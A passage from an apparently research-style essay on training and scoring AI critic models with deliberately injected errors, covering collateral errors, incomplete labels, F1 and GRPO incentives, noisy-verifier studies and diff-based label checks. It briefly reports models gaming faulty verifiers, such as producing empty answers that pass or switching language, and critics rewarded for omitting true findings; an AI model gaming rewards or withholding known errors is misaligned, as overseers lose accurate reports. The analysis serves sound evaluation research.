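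The number of insertions matters as well. If each insertion has an independent probability *p* of adding a collateral error, then the share of items with at least one after *n* insertions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were 1%, an invented figure, a collateral error would be present in 1% of programs with a single insertion, 12% of essays after 13 passes, and 37% of papers with 46 edits. The last two numbers are rough because insertions in the same text are unlikely to be fully independent. Still, a small error rate per edit can affect a large share of the items.

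### An audit that would give a rate

A direct measurement would start with a random sample of corrupted items that have passed the developer's usual filtering. Two people who know the material would check every difference between each item and its original, independently deciding which changes introduced an error and using the repair test to separate collateral errors from consequences. They would also read each corrupted item in full, because a contradiction between two distant passages may not be visible in either edit alone.

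People miss errors too, so the organisers should secretly add a second error to some extra items and measure how often the reviewers find it. If the reviewers found 80% of these and reported collateral errors in 8% of the real sample, the true share would be nearer 10%, provided the secret errors were about as hard to find as the accidental ones. Some items should contain only harmless changes, to show how often the reviewers report errors that aren't there.

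Asking the same injector to return some items unchanged would also be useful, because any new errors in those items would come from copying alone. If these errors were about as common as collateral errors in the corrupted items, developers could focus on stopping the model from rewriting text it doesn't need to change, and worry less about how they word the request for an error.

The sample would have to be larger than those in the existing audits. Even if reviewers missed nothing and found no collateral errors in 59 items, the true share could still be as high as 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 items with no collateral errors, and measuring a share of around 10% to within three percentage points would take nearly 400. Liang and colleagues spent two months and about $50,000 annotating several thousand mathematics questions, which are far shorter than research papers.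 Short mathematics problems and small programs would therefore be the cheapest to audit first.

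## What happens to a critic that reports an unrecorded error

Suppose a critic reports that the corrupted `mean_top` divides by the wrong number. The report is true, but the label describes only the sort order, so an automatic scorer finds no match. Some scoring rules give the critic no credit for this report, while others penalize it, so the critic would have scored higher by leaving it out.

### What each scoring rule does with an extra report

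Recall is the share of the recorded errors that a critic finds. A scorer that uses recall alone ignores unmatched reports, so a critic that reports both the sort and the division gets full marks for `mean_top`. Litvak ranked his AI reviewers by recall, using a language model to match their comments to the planted errors. This rule does not penalize true reports of unrecorded errors, but it also lets a critic raise its score by reporting every possible error it can generate.

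Xi and colleagues prevent this by limiting a critic to ten excerpts from the paper, listed in order of importance. The critic succeeds if at least one excerpt overlaps with the recorded error. GPT-5, the best of the five critics they tested, succeeded on 39.1% of the papers when all ten excerpts counted and on 19.2% when only the first three did. An excerpt that shows a real but unrecorded error carries no direct penalty, but it takes up a place in the list. If a critic's first three excerpts show a serious collateral error, it can list the recorded error no higher than fourth.

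Xi and colleagues started from peer-reviewed papers because a pre-existing error could "unfairly penalize the model" in the same way. This doesn't prevent collateral errors, because they appear only when the injector edits the paper.

Precision is the share of a critic's reports that match a recorded error, and any rule that includes it makes unmatched reports costly. The usual choice is F1, which combines precision with recall:

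F1 = 2 × matches / (reports + recorded errors)

The Jaccard index instead divides the number of matches by the number of distinct errors in either the critic's list or the label's. Both measures reach 1 only if the critic reports every recorded error and nothing else.

In some tests, a critic must give only the number of the first wrong step in a solution. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* uses the example of 1234 × 5678. The solution multiplies 1234 by 8, 7, 6 and 5 in its first four steps and then adds up the results. Suppose a developer asks a language model to insert an error into the first addition, at step 5, and the model also miscopies step 3, writing 7440 for 1234 × 6 instead of 7404. The label gives step 5, so a critic that correctly answers "3" scores zero, while one that misses the copying error and answers "5" gets full marks.

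The critic cannot name both steps, because the format allows only one answer. It may not have reached step 5 at all. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, instruct their critic to stop at the first error it finds. If the unrecorded error came after step 5, the correct answer would still be 5 and the incomplete label would do no harm.

### Three critiques of `mean_top`

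Suppose critique A of the corrupted function reports the sort, B reports the sort and the division, and C reports only the division. D falsely claims that the function crashes on an empty list. The table shows each critique's score against the label and against a complete record of the two new errors.

| Critique | Reports | Recall, label | Jaccard, label | F1, label | F1, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
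| A | Sort | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | Sort and division | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | Division | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| D | Invented crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When F1 is computed against the label, B ranks below A and loses a third of its marks because it also reported the unrecorded error. B ranks above A when the complete record is used. C ties with A on the complete record, but against the label it scores zero, the same as D, which reported a bug that doesn't exist.

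A critic's best response to such a rule depends on how well it can guess which error the label records. Suppose there is one recorded error, the critic's best report matches it with probability *p*, and its second-best report matches it with probability *q*. Making only the best report gives an expected F1 of *p*. Making both gives ⅔(*p* + *q*), which is higher only if *q* is more than half of *p*, whether or not the second report is true.

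A critic that sees both errors in `mean_top` but has no idea which one the injector intended has *p* = *q* = ½. It should report both, for an expected score of 0.67 instead of 0.5. Now suppose it has seen thousands of corrupted programs and can tell that a wrong sort order is the sort of thing injectors plant, so that *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1. Reporting both still gives 0.67, but reporting the sort alone gives 0.9. The better a critic gets at recognising planted errors, the more it gains from keeping quiet about the others. (With the Jaccard index and one recorded error, a second report helps only if *q* is greater than *p*, so it never helps at all.)

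### Precision when the record is incomplete

Let *r* be the number of a critic's reports that match a recorded error, *c* the number that are genuine but unrecorded, and *h* the number that are false. Then

measured precision = *r* / (*r* + *c* + *h*)

true precision = (*r* + *c*) / (*r* + *c* + *h*)

Measured precision is too low by *c* / (*r* + *c* + *h*), the share of reports that are true but unrecorded. Such reports may describe collateral errors, pre-existing errors, or consequences of the recorded error that the matching rule fails to connect to it. Critique B has a measured precision of 1/2 and a true precision of 1. A critique that reported the sort and the invented crash would have a measured and true precision of 1/2.

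*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a preprint, counts every report that doesn't match a planted error as a false positive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then inserted five errors into each in separate sessions. Song compared ten ways of having models review them, across 900 review sessions. Average precision ranged from 21% to 35%. Song acknowledges that a correct report of a pre-existing defect counts against the reviewer. A report of a collateral error also counts against the reviewer, because the scorer compares reports only with the planted errors.

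One reviewer, GPT-5.4, had an average precision of 28.6% when it could see the original request. Its real precision would be about 36% if a tenth of its unmatched reports were true, and about 64% if half were.

Nobody knows which figure is closer, because Song did not check these reports by hand. Reviewers from other model families produced 1,995 unmatched reports and labelled 54.7% of them major or critical, which could mean that many describe real defects or only that the reviewers overstate severity. When Claude reviewed its own work, the share was 28.2%, so if the severity labels are informative, this scoring method may disadvantage outside reviewers more than Claude. On the other hand, a keyword search attributed 9.4% of the 1,995 reports to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often a claim that some feature or tool doesn't exist. Song did not validate that classification either.

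Litvak made the opposite choice and refused to calculate precision: "Recall is now measurable; precision is not." He thinks measuring it would take experts who verify every comment. In his results, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and made 512 comments. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught the fewest errors, 30, and made 125 comments. If someone skipped the expert check, counted one comment for each caught error and treated all the others as false, GPT-5.5 would have a precision of 14%, the second lowest of the 11 systems, and Reviewer3 would have the highest, 24%.

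Claude Opus 4.8 would rank first on F1, although it came eighth by the number of errors caught. Litvak's data are not enough to tell whether these rankings are right. They might be, if the systems that caught more errors also made more false claims, but they might be wrong if those systems found more of the real mistakes that were in the papers from the start.

### Matches that credit the wrong error

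Measured precision is a lower bound only if the matches are right, and some matching rules are so lenient that they can give a critic credit for the wrong error. Under Song's rule, a report needs two points to match a recorded error. It scores three points for giving the same line number as the recorded error, or one point for a line number within five lines of it. It scores up to four more for using the same keywords as the label, and one for naming the same type of error.

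Under this rule C might get full marks. The division is on the line after the sort, which earns one point, and it would earn a second if the critic assigned it to the same broad type as the recorded error. A report of a collateral error on the same line as the recorded one would match even if the two errors had nothing else in common. Song acknowledges that location alone is enough, and did not check the matches by hand.

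Xi and colleagues check whether the passage a critic quotes overlaps with the recorded error, which includes any passage that the injector changed or that a model labels as affected by the error. Including affected passages makes sense because a change to an algorithm's stated purpose, for example, can make a distant claim about its running time wrong, and a critic that finds that claim deserves credit. But if the injector also accidentally introduced another mistake in one of those passages, a critic that quotes the passage because of that mistake gets credit for finding the planted error.

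An earlier step in the same pipeline could make collateral errors outside those passages more common. To remove easy examples, Xi and colleagues had the injecting model look for its own error in the corrupted paper, and they discarded the errors it found. About half of the errors that reached this filter survived. Some may have survived because they were subtle, and others because the model had also introduced a more obvious mistake elsewhere in the paper and reported that instead. In the second case, the filter would favor papers in which a critic is also likely to report the unintended mistake. This is conjecture, since Xi and colleagues do not describe what the model reported when it missed the inserted error.

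These generous matches do not cancel out the penalties for unrecorded errors. One critic may get credit for reporting a collateral error on the same line as the recorded one, while another is penalized because the collateral error it reported was on a different page. Both scores then depend on where the injector accidentally introduced errors.

### From score to training signal

In a test, an incomplete label produces a misleading number. In training, it can change the critic. A common method of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same item and gives each an advantage:

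advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If A, B and C form a group and their F1 scores are the rewards, the advantages are:

| Critique | From the label | From both errors |
|---|---|---|
| A: sort | +1.07 | −0.71 |
| B: sort and division | +0.27 | +1.41 |
| C: division | −1.34 | −0.71 |

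Training with the complete record would favour the thorough critique and discourage the two partial ones equally, whereas training with the label mostly encourages A and discourages C.

B still gets a small push upwards, but only because C's zero pulls the average down. As training makes C rarer, more groups will contain only critiques like A and B. In a group with one of each, A gets +1 and B gets −1. Their scores differ by only a third of a mark, but normalizing by the standard deviation turns that into a full-strength signal against mentioning the division.

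If the invented crash, D, joins the original group, the label gives C and D the same advantage, −0.96. The complete record would give +0.23 to C and −1.61 to D. The label therefore still discourages false reports, which is much of the reason for using precision, but it discourages C's true report just as strongly.

With recall-only rewards, A and B both score 1 and get an advantage of +0.71, so B isn't penalized, but C scores 0 and gets −1.41. A report that scores zero in a test can therefore be penalized in training, because GRPO compares it with critiques that scored higher. If every critique in the group reported only the division, all the scores and advantages would be zero, and the critic would learn nothing from that item.

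Zhang and colleagues used the Jaccard index to train their critic of image descriptions by another method, direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected critique. Let *G* be the set of errors that GPT-4o inserted into an answer and *C* the set that a critique reports. They ranked critiques by

score = |*G* ∩ *C*| / |*G* ∪ *C*| + α × (GPT-4o's rating of the critique)

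where the vertical bars mean the number of errors in a set and α is a weight. They included the Jaccard index because longer critiques tend to contain nitpicks, and the index lowers the score for each report that matches nothing.

A true report of an unrecorded error also matches nothing in the label. If one applied this formula to `mean_top`, the first term would be 1 for A and 1/2 for B, so B would be preferred only if GPT-4o rated it higher by more than 1/(2α). Otherwise B would be rejected in favor of A, though they differ only in B's correct sentence about the division. The effect is weaker when the label records more errors. With five inserted errors, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, a critique that finds all of them and one unrecorded error still gets 5/6.

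With feedback from Zhang and colleagues' critic, Qwen2-VL-7B improved on seven of eight benchmarks, including from 61.4% to 73.2% on one test of mathematics with images, and got worse on the eighth. So if GPT-4o did add unrecorded errors to the training answers, the critic was still useful. Zhang and colleagues had no complete record of the errors to compare with, so it is unknown whether one would have produced a better critic.

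### Teaching silence by example

Some critics, like Wang and colleagues' critic of Lean translations, learn by imitating written critiques. Their training raises the probability of each successive word of a target critique, and they receive no score.

For `mean_top`, the target would describe the sort and then end. A critic that had noticed the division could mention it next, but training raises the probability of stopping there and so lowers the total probability of continuing. The critic learns from the example that a review of this program should be one sentence long, even though nothing in the data labels a comment about the division as false.

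How far this generalises depends on how often the labels are incomplete. Suppose many training items each contain two visible errors, and the label records both in a share *s* of the items and only one in the rest. If nothing about the second error indicates whether the label includes it, a critic that imitates the targets will learn to mention it about *s* of the time. If *s* is 90%, the critic would omit the second error about one time in ten.

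A critic that maximises F1 would behave differently. If it knows which of the two errors is certain to be in the label, reporting both scores 1 when the label is complete and 2/3 when it is not, while reporting only the certain one scores 2/3 and 1 respectively. Reporting both is therefore better whenever *s* is above one half, and an occasional collateral error would not affect what the critic learns to do. But if the injector follows an instruction to insert exactly one error, as in *Tricky²*, a second genuine error is never in the label, so *s* is zero and both methods teach the critic to stop after reporting one.

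The other danger is that a critic may be able to recognise collateral errors, because an accidental copying slip doesn't look much like an error that a model invented on purpose. The critic could then learn to report invented errors and ignore slips, even if the slips were rare. That would matter outside the benchmark, because many mistakes in real programs and papers are slips. CriticGPT did learn to omit types of error that were rare among its insertions, although its human raters could credit bugs that weren't in the label.

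### Experiments with rewards that miss correct answers

The closest experimental evidence comes from models that learn to solve mathematics and programming problems. A verifier, a program or model that checks each answer, sometimes rejects a correct one, which researchers call a false negative. A critic's correct report of an unrecorded error is also a false negative if it receives no reward.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the pattern of the errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors, which don't depend on what the answer contains, mostly slow learning. Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, so the model can learn to avoid or exploit them.

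There is good evidence that models tolerate random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, while reversing every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers. The model's average score late in training was within one percentage point of its score with correct results when 20% of the groups were reversed, and within about two points when 30% were. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

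Plesner and colleagues explain why so much of the signal survives. Reversing all the results in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, ignoring complications from other parts of the training method. At *p* = 0.2, the average advantage still has the right sign and is 60% of its correct size. Errors that affected individual answers did more damage. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this comes from only two training runs.

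Other models are less tolerant of wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi review experiments by Lv and colleagues in which one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

The argument about reversed groups doesn't apply to collateral errors. In the `mean_top` example, the label moves the largest advantage from B to A rather than shrinking or reversing the correct advantages. Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, and they note that their controlled experiments do not represent a verifier with lasting blind spots. A missing label is a lasting blind spot because the same omission recurs every time the critic is given the item.

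Experiments with lasting or systematic errors found more harm. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. Training with those false negatives slowed early learning and led to a final score of 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when the false negatives were corrected. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by Zhu, who replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Performance fell by 1.5 percentage points with 10% of the references wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A wrong reference resembles a collateral error in one respect, since the fault stays attached to the item.

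*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) focuses on false negatives because strict answer-matching rules reject so many valid answers in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that when rejections depended on answer formatting, training reached a score of 20.4, and adjusting for the false-negative rate raised it to 31.2. With real verifiers, the same adjustment gained only 1 to 3 points. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that errors in real verifiers are systematic, so predicting their effect requires knowing their pattern as well as their rate.

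*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such patterns by building chosen faults into an otherwise correct verifier of arithmetic problems. When the verifier rejected correct answers across a whole category, the model stopped improving before it reached its normal level. A model whose verifier rejected answers in English learned to answer in Chinese. When an error has no label, a critic can adapt more easily, by not reporting it.

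Missing labels can also give too much credit. Critique A scores 1 when it deserves 2/3, so an incomplete critique gets the reward meant for a complete one. This is closer to a false positive, where a verifier accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi consider false positives more dangerous than false negatives when a model can produce them at will. Rad and colleagues found a small difference between the two even when the errors were random. With the useful signal cut to 30% of normal, their model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

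In the worst cases Gupta and Joshi describe, models learned to produce empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. Missing labels alone should not have that effect on a critic, because it still has to find the recorded error to earn its reward. More plausibly, the critic would become good at finding planted errors and report little else.

### What happened to critics trained on inserted errors

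Tang and colleagues' experiment seems at first to show this kind of damage. They trained the same 72-billion-parameter model to criticise mathematical solutions, using its own critiques as training data, and compared three ways of producing those critiques. In the bug-injection method, the model inserted an error into a correct solution, then criticised and corrected the result. In the direct method, it criticised other models' solutions without help. In the contrastive method, it first studied a correct solution to the same problem.

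The main measure was how often the critic's corrected solution was right. Before any training, the model scored 53.0%. With the full set of 170,000 training examples, the contrastive critic reached 58.3% and the direct critic levelled off at about 55.1%. The bug-injection critic fell to 49.0%, below its score before training.

Tang and colleagues blame the inserted bugs, which in the cases they studied were simple and repetitive, mostly slips in basic arithmetic and confused variables, while real mistakes are more varied. They did not look for unrecorded errors. Incomplete labels could have contributed, but nothing in the results suggests that they did, and Tang and colleagues' explanation is sufficient.

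*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* used a rule-based injector, so the label for each inserted error was exact. Models trained on this data still did badly on real errors, which suggests that missing labels are not the main reason critics struggle with them.

After training, one small model recognised 94% of inserted errors in sudoku puzzles, but only 8% of the errors that a version of the same model had made by itself. On multiplication, another model's recognition rate fell from 83% to 20%. In the best result, the rate fell from 100% to 78%, but the share of errors that the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%.

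The inserted errors were also realistic. The researchers took 100 multiplication errors that a model had made naturally and drew 10,000 samples from the injector for each one. With all three models, the injector reproduced at least 95% of these errors exactly at least once. The researchers conclude that a model's own errors depend on the context in which it makes them, and that training on inserted errors does not prepare it for those contexts. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and checked their own work on toy problems, so the numbers may not apply to a large critic that checks someone else's work. But the study shows that a critic can fail on natural errors even when its labels are complete.

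The harm in the `mean_top` example follows from arithmetic, and the studies of faulty rewards make it plausible that critics would learn from such scores. But none of these experiments isolates the effect of collateral errors, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much worse a critic becomes when its labels are incomplete.

Testing how missing labels affect a critic would not be difficult. A developer could plant two errors in each of several thousand programs and train two critics on them, one with labels for both errors and one with a label for only the first. If the second critic reported fewer errors of the second kind in new programs, the missing labels would be the cause. Repeating this with the second label missing from 5%, 20% and 60% of the programs would show whether the harm grows steadily or appears only when most programs lack the label.

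## Finding the change by comparing the two versions

A developer who corrupts items usually still has the originals, so a program can compare each corrupted item with its original and list every difference. This list, called a diff, is the most direct way to look for collateral errors because it includes changes that the injector made by accident or left out of the label.

### How a program computes a diff

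A common method finds the longest stretch of text that the two versions share, then repeats the search on the text before and after it until nothing more matches. Anything between the matching stretches is a change. It is a replacement if both versions have text there, a deletion if only the original does, and an insertion if only the new version does. Python's documentation describes this method for difflib, the language's standard module for comparing sequences. Given "abxcd" and "abcd", for example, difflib matches "ab" and "cd", which leaves the deletion of "x" as the only change.

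Programmers usually compare whole lines. For `mean_top`, a line diff looks like this, with a minus for each line removed and a plus for each line added:

```diff
-    top = sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]
-    return sum(top) / len(top)
+    best = sorted(xs)[:k]
+    return sum(best) / k
```

The first three lines match, and the two changed lines are next to each other, so they form a single block. A developer who counted blocks to check that the injector had inserted only one error would find one block and accept the function, missing the extra error in the divisor.

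A program can also compare tokens, which are the separate names, symbols and numbers in the code. The same method then finds four changes:

| Change | Original | Corrupted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | `top` | `best` | Harmless |
| Deletion | `, reverse=True` | | Recorded error |
| Replacement | `top` | `best` | Harmless |
| Replacement | `len(top)` | `k` | Collateral error |

The divisor now has its own row. But there are four changes and only two errors, so counting changes doesn't give the number of errors at this level either.

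Single characters are too small a unit for comparing the two versions. If the injector replaces "top" with "best", a character diff keeps the shared "t" and shows "bes" inserted before it and "op" deleted after it. *HyperEdit* (2025), a method for editing text with language models, compares lines first, then characters only within the lines that changed. For prose, comparing words avoids most of these fragments.

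Other tools compare programs by their syntax trees, which represent the code's grammatical structure. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) describes one such tool, GumTree, which pairs up corresponding parts of the two trees, then produces a short list of updates, insertions, deletions and moves that turns one tree into the other. For `mean_top`, the list would include deleting an argument from the call to `sorted`. The list leaves out changes in spacing, and it can show a statement that the injector moved as a move, where a line diff would show a deletion and an insertion. According to *BDiff* (2025), people often find GumTree's output easier to understand than an ordinary line diff.

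However, these tools sometimes pair the wrong parts, which makes the list of changes longer or more confusing. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) tested several of them, and the older ones had F-scores of about 94% for pairing statements, while the paper's own tool reached 99.7%. Worse, many syntax trees leave out comments, so an injector could write a false comment and the tree diff wouldn't show it. A text diff can't omit anything, because its changes have to turn one version into the other exactly. It is therefore safer to find the changes with a text diff and use a syntax tree, if at all, to help interpret them.

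### Checking and completing the label

A developer can use a diff to set the label's location instead of asking the injector for it. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 both write each faulty Lean translation and state where the error was, so the location depended on the same model that might have made a mistake. A diff between the correct and faulty translations would have given the location independently.

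A diff can show where a text changed without showing what is wrong with it. *What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026) measures this gap using transcripts of people reciting the Quran from memory, where the correct text is fixed. A plain diff against that text located 126 of the 162 events that annotators had marked, with an F1 of 0.826. When the diff also had to identify the kind of event, F1 fell to 0.525. It did well on omissions and substitutions but scored zero on the other eight kinds. It could also merge two opening formulas into one insertion, much as the line diff merges the two errors in `mean_top`. In a pilot test, two language-model agents reached an F1 of 0.892 with the kinds included, so a capable model can supply much of the interpretation that a diff lacks.

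The developer can also reject any item that changed outside the intended place. This is most useful when the injector rewrites the whole item, because the diff will show a `<` miscopied as `<=` even a hundred lines from the planted error. If the label for `mean_top` gives only the line with the sort, the program discards the function because the next line also changed. It would also discard a version in which the injector had merely renamed the variable, but the developer loses only one item.

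The check fails if both errors are inside the span. Suppose the injector had written the last two lines as one:

```python
    return sum(sorted(xs)[:k]) / k
```

The wrong sort and the wrong divisor are now on the same line, so a rule that allows changes to that line will accept both.

Some injectors return a quotation from the original paper together with its replacement. If an injector misquotes a subscript and repeats the mistake in the replacement, a diff of the two passages would miss it. Comparing the finished paper with the original would reveal it, along with mistakes that software makes when it inserts the replacement, such as the doubled exponent in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark.

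To catch errors inside the permitted span, a person or model has to read the diff, decide which changes belong together, and apply the repair test to anything that looks wrong. For `mean_top`, the checker would treat the two renamings as one harmless change, match the deleted argument to the existing label, and record the divisor as a second error. A critic that reports both errors would then get full marks.

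Some evidence suggests that language models can do this from a diff. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models did better on tasks such as writing review comments when given a diff instead of two separate pieces of code. But a model may see a change without understanding why it is wrong. *LLM4SZZ* (2025), a method for tracing a bug back to the edit that introduced it, tests for this. The model first writes a hint about which statements cause the bug and which fix it. It then receives the hint with the relevant code from one version at a time, and decides whether that version contains the bug. A wrong answer on either version is taken to mean that the model doesn't understand the bug. A developer could give a checker the same test on errors already in the labels before trusting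 it to add new ones.

### Data sets that take their records from diffs

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a data set for training models to repair programs, makes the most thorough use of diffs, and its record of errors also determines part of the reward. An agent broke working machine-learning projects after being told only how many files, blocks and lines to change, with no list of bug types.

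After the agent finishes, the pipeline works out what it did by taking the diff between the clean and broken projects. It matches each change to the step at which the agent made it and drops any recorded change that is absent from the broken project. It then undoes the changes one by one, starting with those most likely to matter, until the project's score returns to normal. Finally, it applies each change alone to the clean project. If the project crashes, or its score falls by more than the usual variation between runs, the change counts as a bug. If the score stays within that variation, the change is a "decoy", and the grader ignores it. In the hardest tier of the benchmark, 1,042 of 1,068 changes (97.6%) caused a crash or a lower score when applied alone.

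Because the record starts from the diff, the pipeline tests accidental changes just as it tests deliberate ones. This helps defend against collateral errors, but the defence depends on what counts as one change. Wu and colleagues treat a patch as one bug even if it covers several blocks, and 364 patches in their initial benchmark covered 580 blocks. If the agent had rewritten both lines of `mean_top` in one patch, the pipeline would have recorded a single bug.

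Splitting the patch into its smallest parts would cause a different problem. If a program applies only the first renaming to the original `mean_top`, the next line still refers to `top`, which no longer exists, and the function crashes on every non-empty list. Half of a harmless change would then count as a serious bug. The diff doesn't show which changes belong together, so someone has to group them before testing.

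The pipeline also detects an error only if it lowers the score. If a project never calls `mean_top` with a list shorter than *k*, the wrong divisor has no effect, and the pipeline would label it a decoy even though a critic would be right to report it. Even an error that lowers the score by itself can go undetected when the project contains other changes. When Claude Opus 5 tried to repair projects with ten changed blocks, 69% of its runs restored the clean score, but only 53% both restored it and fixed the verified bugs.

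Szalontai and colleagues had the injector write the diff itself. They found that models asked for a whole buggy program often returned the original unchanged, so they trained a model to mark the lines it removed and added. Its training examples came from programmers who had submitted both a rejected and an accepted solution to the same problem. To keep harmless changes out of these examples, they first put all the programs into a standard format. They also dropped pairs whose removed and added lines contained almost the same characters in a different order, which excludes a change from *a* + *b* to *b* + *a*. (It excludes a change from *a* − *b* to *b* − *a* as well, and that is usually a bug.)

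They then drew ten corruptions of each of 3,438 correct programs and discarded any that were duplicates, were unchanged, had changed too much, didn't parse, or still passed every test. This left 12,629 programs, or about 37%. A failed test proves that a program has at least one error, but none of these filters detects whether it has more. This matters little for a repair benchmark, because the repaired program has to pass all the tests. Training a critic on these programs would still require counting the errors in each diff, and the median program has three changed lines.

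*WitnessGym* (2026) relies more on the injecting agent. Its prompt requires a non-empty diff and a failure of the intended kind, and forbids changes to build files, public interfaces and, in most cases, tests. The agent must not claim success if the failure is unrelated to the bug it inserted. It also returns a list of the files it changed, which would let a program catch edits to forbidden files, but not a second bug in a permitted file.

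### How FLAWS locates an error

*FLAWS*, the benchmark of errors in research papers, writes its labels by combining the injector's list of changes with a second model's assessment of what those changes affect. It doesn't use a diff of the finished paper.

The injecting model first reads the paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it, and lists the paper's main claims. For each claim, it invents one error that would undermine the claim. It returns the original and modified wording of each passage to be changed, along with an explanation. A fresh instance of the model then checks that the change introduces an error, and another predicts whether a model reviewing the paper would find the error too easily.

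A program searches the source for the original wording and replaces it. If there is no exact match, difflib's SequenceMatcher looks for the closest passage and gives it a similarity score:

similarity = 2*M* / *T*

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in the two passages. The program makes the replacement only if the score is above 0.9. For two passages of 300 characters each, up to 29 characters can therefore fail to match. Xi and colleagues chose this threshold to be cautious about misquotations, and it does rule out invented passages, but 29 characters are more than enough for a missing "not".

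Next, a fresh instance of the model receives the paper, the claim, both wordings and the explanation, and lists every passage that the error makes incorrect. Xi and colleagues add these passages to the modified ones and use the combined set as the location recorded in the label. They discard errors that the injecting model can find itself, require the remaining papers to compile into PDFs, and pick one error at random for each paper.

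The table shows how many errors remained after each step, with the number of papers in brackets:

| Step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing errors | 4,025 (623) | 9,154 (623) |
| Checking validity | 4,008 (623) | 9,105 (623) |
| Predicting difficulty | 3,373 (623) | 1,722 (552) |
| Placing the change in the paper | 2,971 (573) | 1,358 (476) |
| Removing errors the injecting model found | 1,560 (526) | 632 (341) |
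| Compiling the PDF | 1,287 (448) | 468 (265) |
| Choosing one error per paper | 448 (448) | 265 (265) |

Only about 5% of the invented errors ended up in the benchmark. Most of the filtering removed easy errors, and no step tested for unintended extra ones. The validity check removed 66 of 13,179 errors, but people who later audited a sample judged about 7% of it invalid, so a model's approval at that step is weak evidence that an error is valid.

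To compare a critic's quotation with a passage in the label, the scorer counts how many words it would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one into the other. This number is the word-level Levenshtein distance, and the score is

similarity = 1 − distance / number of words in the longer passage

The scorer also compares every run of consecutive sentences in each passage with the whole of the other passage, and keeps the highest word score. A quotation matches if that score is above 0.5 or if a model judge decides that the two passages are the same excerpt.

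Xi and colleagues print one case in full, from a paper on reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's papers. In the original, a bid doubles a reviewer's score for a paper. The injecting model changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1, which is too little to support the paper's finding that colluders obtained up to 30% of the papers they wanted. The second model added five passages to the label, all reporting how often collusion succeeded. The injecting model hadn't changed these passages, so a diff would not have marked them.

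Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted four passages from this paper and missed the error. Grok 4 quoted seven, and the sixth was the sentence whose formula the injector had altered. The word score was 0.62, probably because the label held the formula in LaTeX while Grok 4 had read it in the PDF. The model judge wrongly rejected the match, but the answer still counted as correct because either method could establish a match.

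### Credit for the right passage and the wrong error

If the label includes the affected passages, a critic gets credit for noticing a consequence of the planted error, such as a 30% success rate that is too high for such a weak bonus to produce. But a critic can also quote the same result for an unrelated reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both listed a different passage first, which describes how the paper's researchers made up missing authorship records and similarity scores for one of their data sets. That made-up data was already in the original paper. If either critic had instead quoted the 30% result as a conclusion that artificial data can't support, it would have received credit for finding the planted error.

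The scorer could not have detected this because the judge receives only the critics' quotations, not the explanations they have to give for the errors they report. The judge checks whether the critic and the label point to the same text, and its instructions forbid it to assess whether the reported error is correct.

The word score can even match different passages. Suppose one sentence in a paper reads "On the first dataset, the method improves accuracy by 4%" and another reads "On the second dataset, the method improves accuracy by 9%". They differ in two of their ten words, so their similarity is 0.8. If the injector changed the first number and the critic objects to the second, the scorer counts a match. Long quotations can also cause false matches. If a critic quotes three sentences because the last one is wrong, and the label contains the first, the scorer finds a perfect match because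 it compares the sentences separately.

Xi and colleagues checked twice how often the scorer gives undeserved credit, and the results seem to conflict. In a trial on 20 other papers, manual inspection found that about a third of its matches were wrong. In the later check on the benchmark, people rejected only 6 of 68 matches (9%). But that check left out 32 cases in which the two annotators disagreed, and those were presumably the hardest, so the true rate of wrong matches is probably higher. Neither check separates critics that found a different real error from critics that were mistaken.

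A developer can check for this problem by listing the changed and affected passages separately and scoring each critic twice, once on the changed passages alone and once on both lists. If a critic does almost as well on the changed passages alone, the wider label makes little difference. If its score depends heavily on the affected passages, someone should read a sample of its explanations before trusting the score. Under either score, a critic gets no credit for finding a collateral error in a passage that isn't on either list.

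### Errors that leave no text behind

Deletions are awkward to label by location. According to Python's documentation, difflib gives each change a start and end position in both versions, and for a deletion the two positions in the new version are the same. The location is therefore a point between two characters, with no text for a critic to quote.

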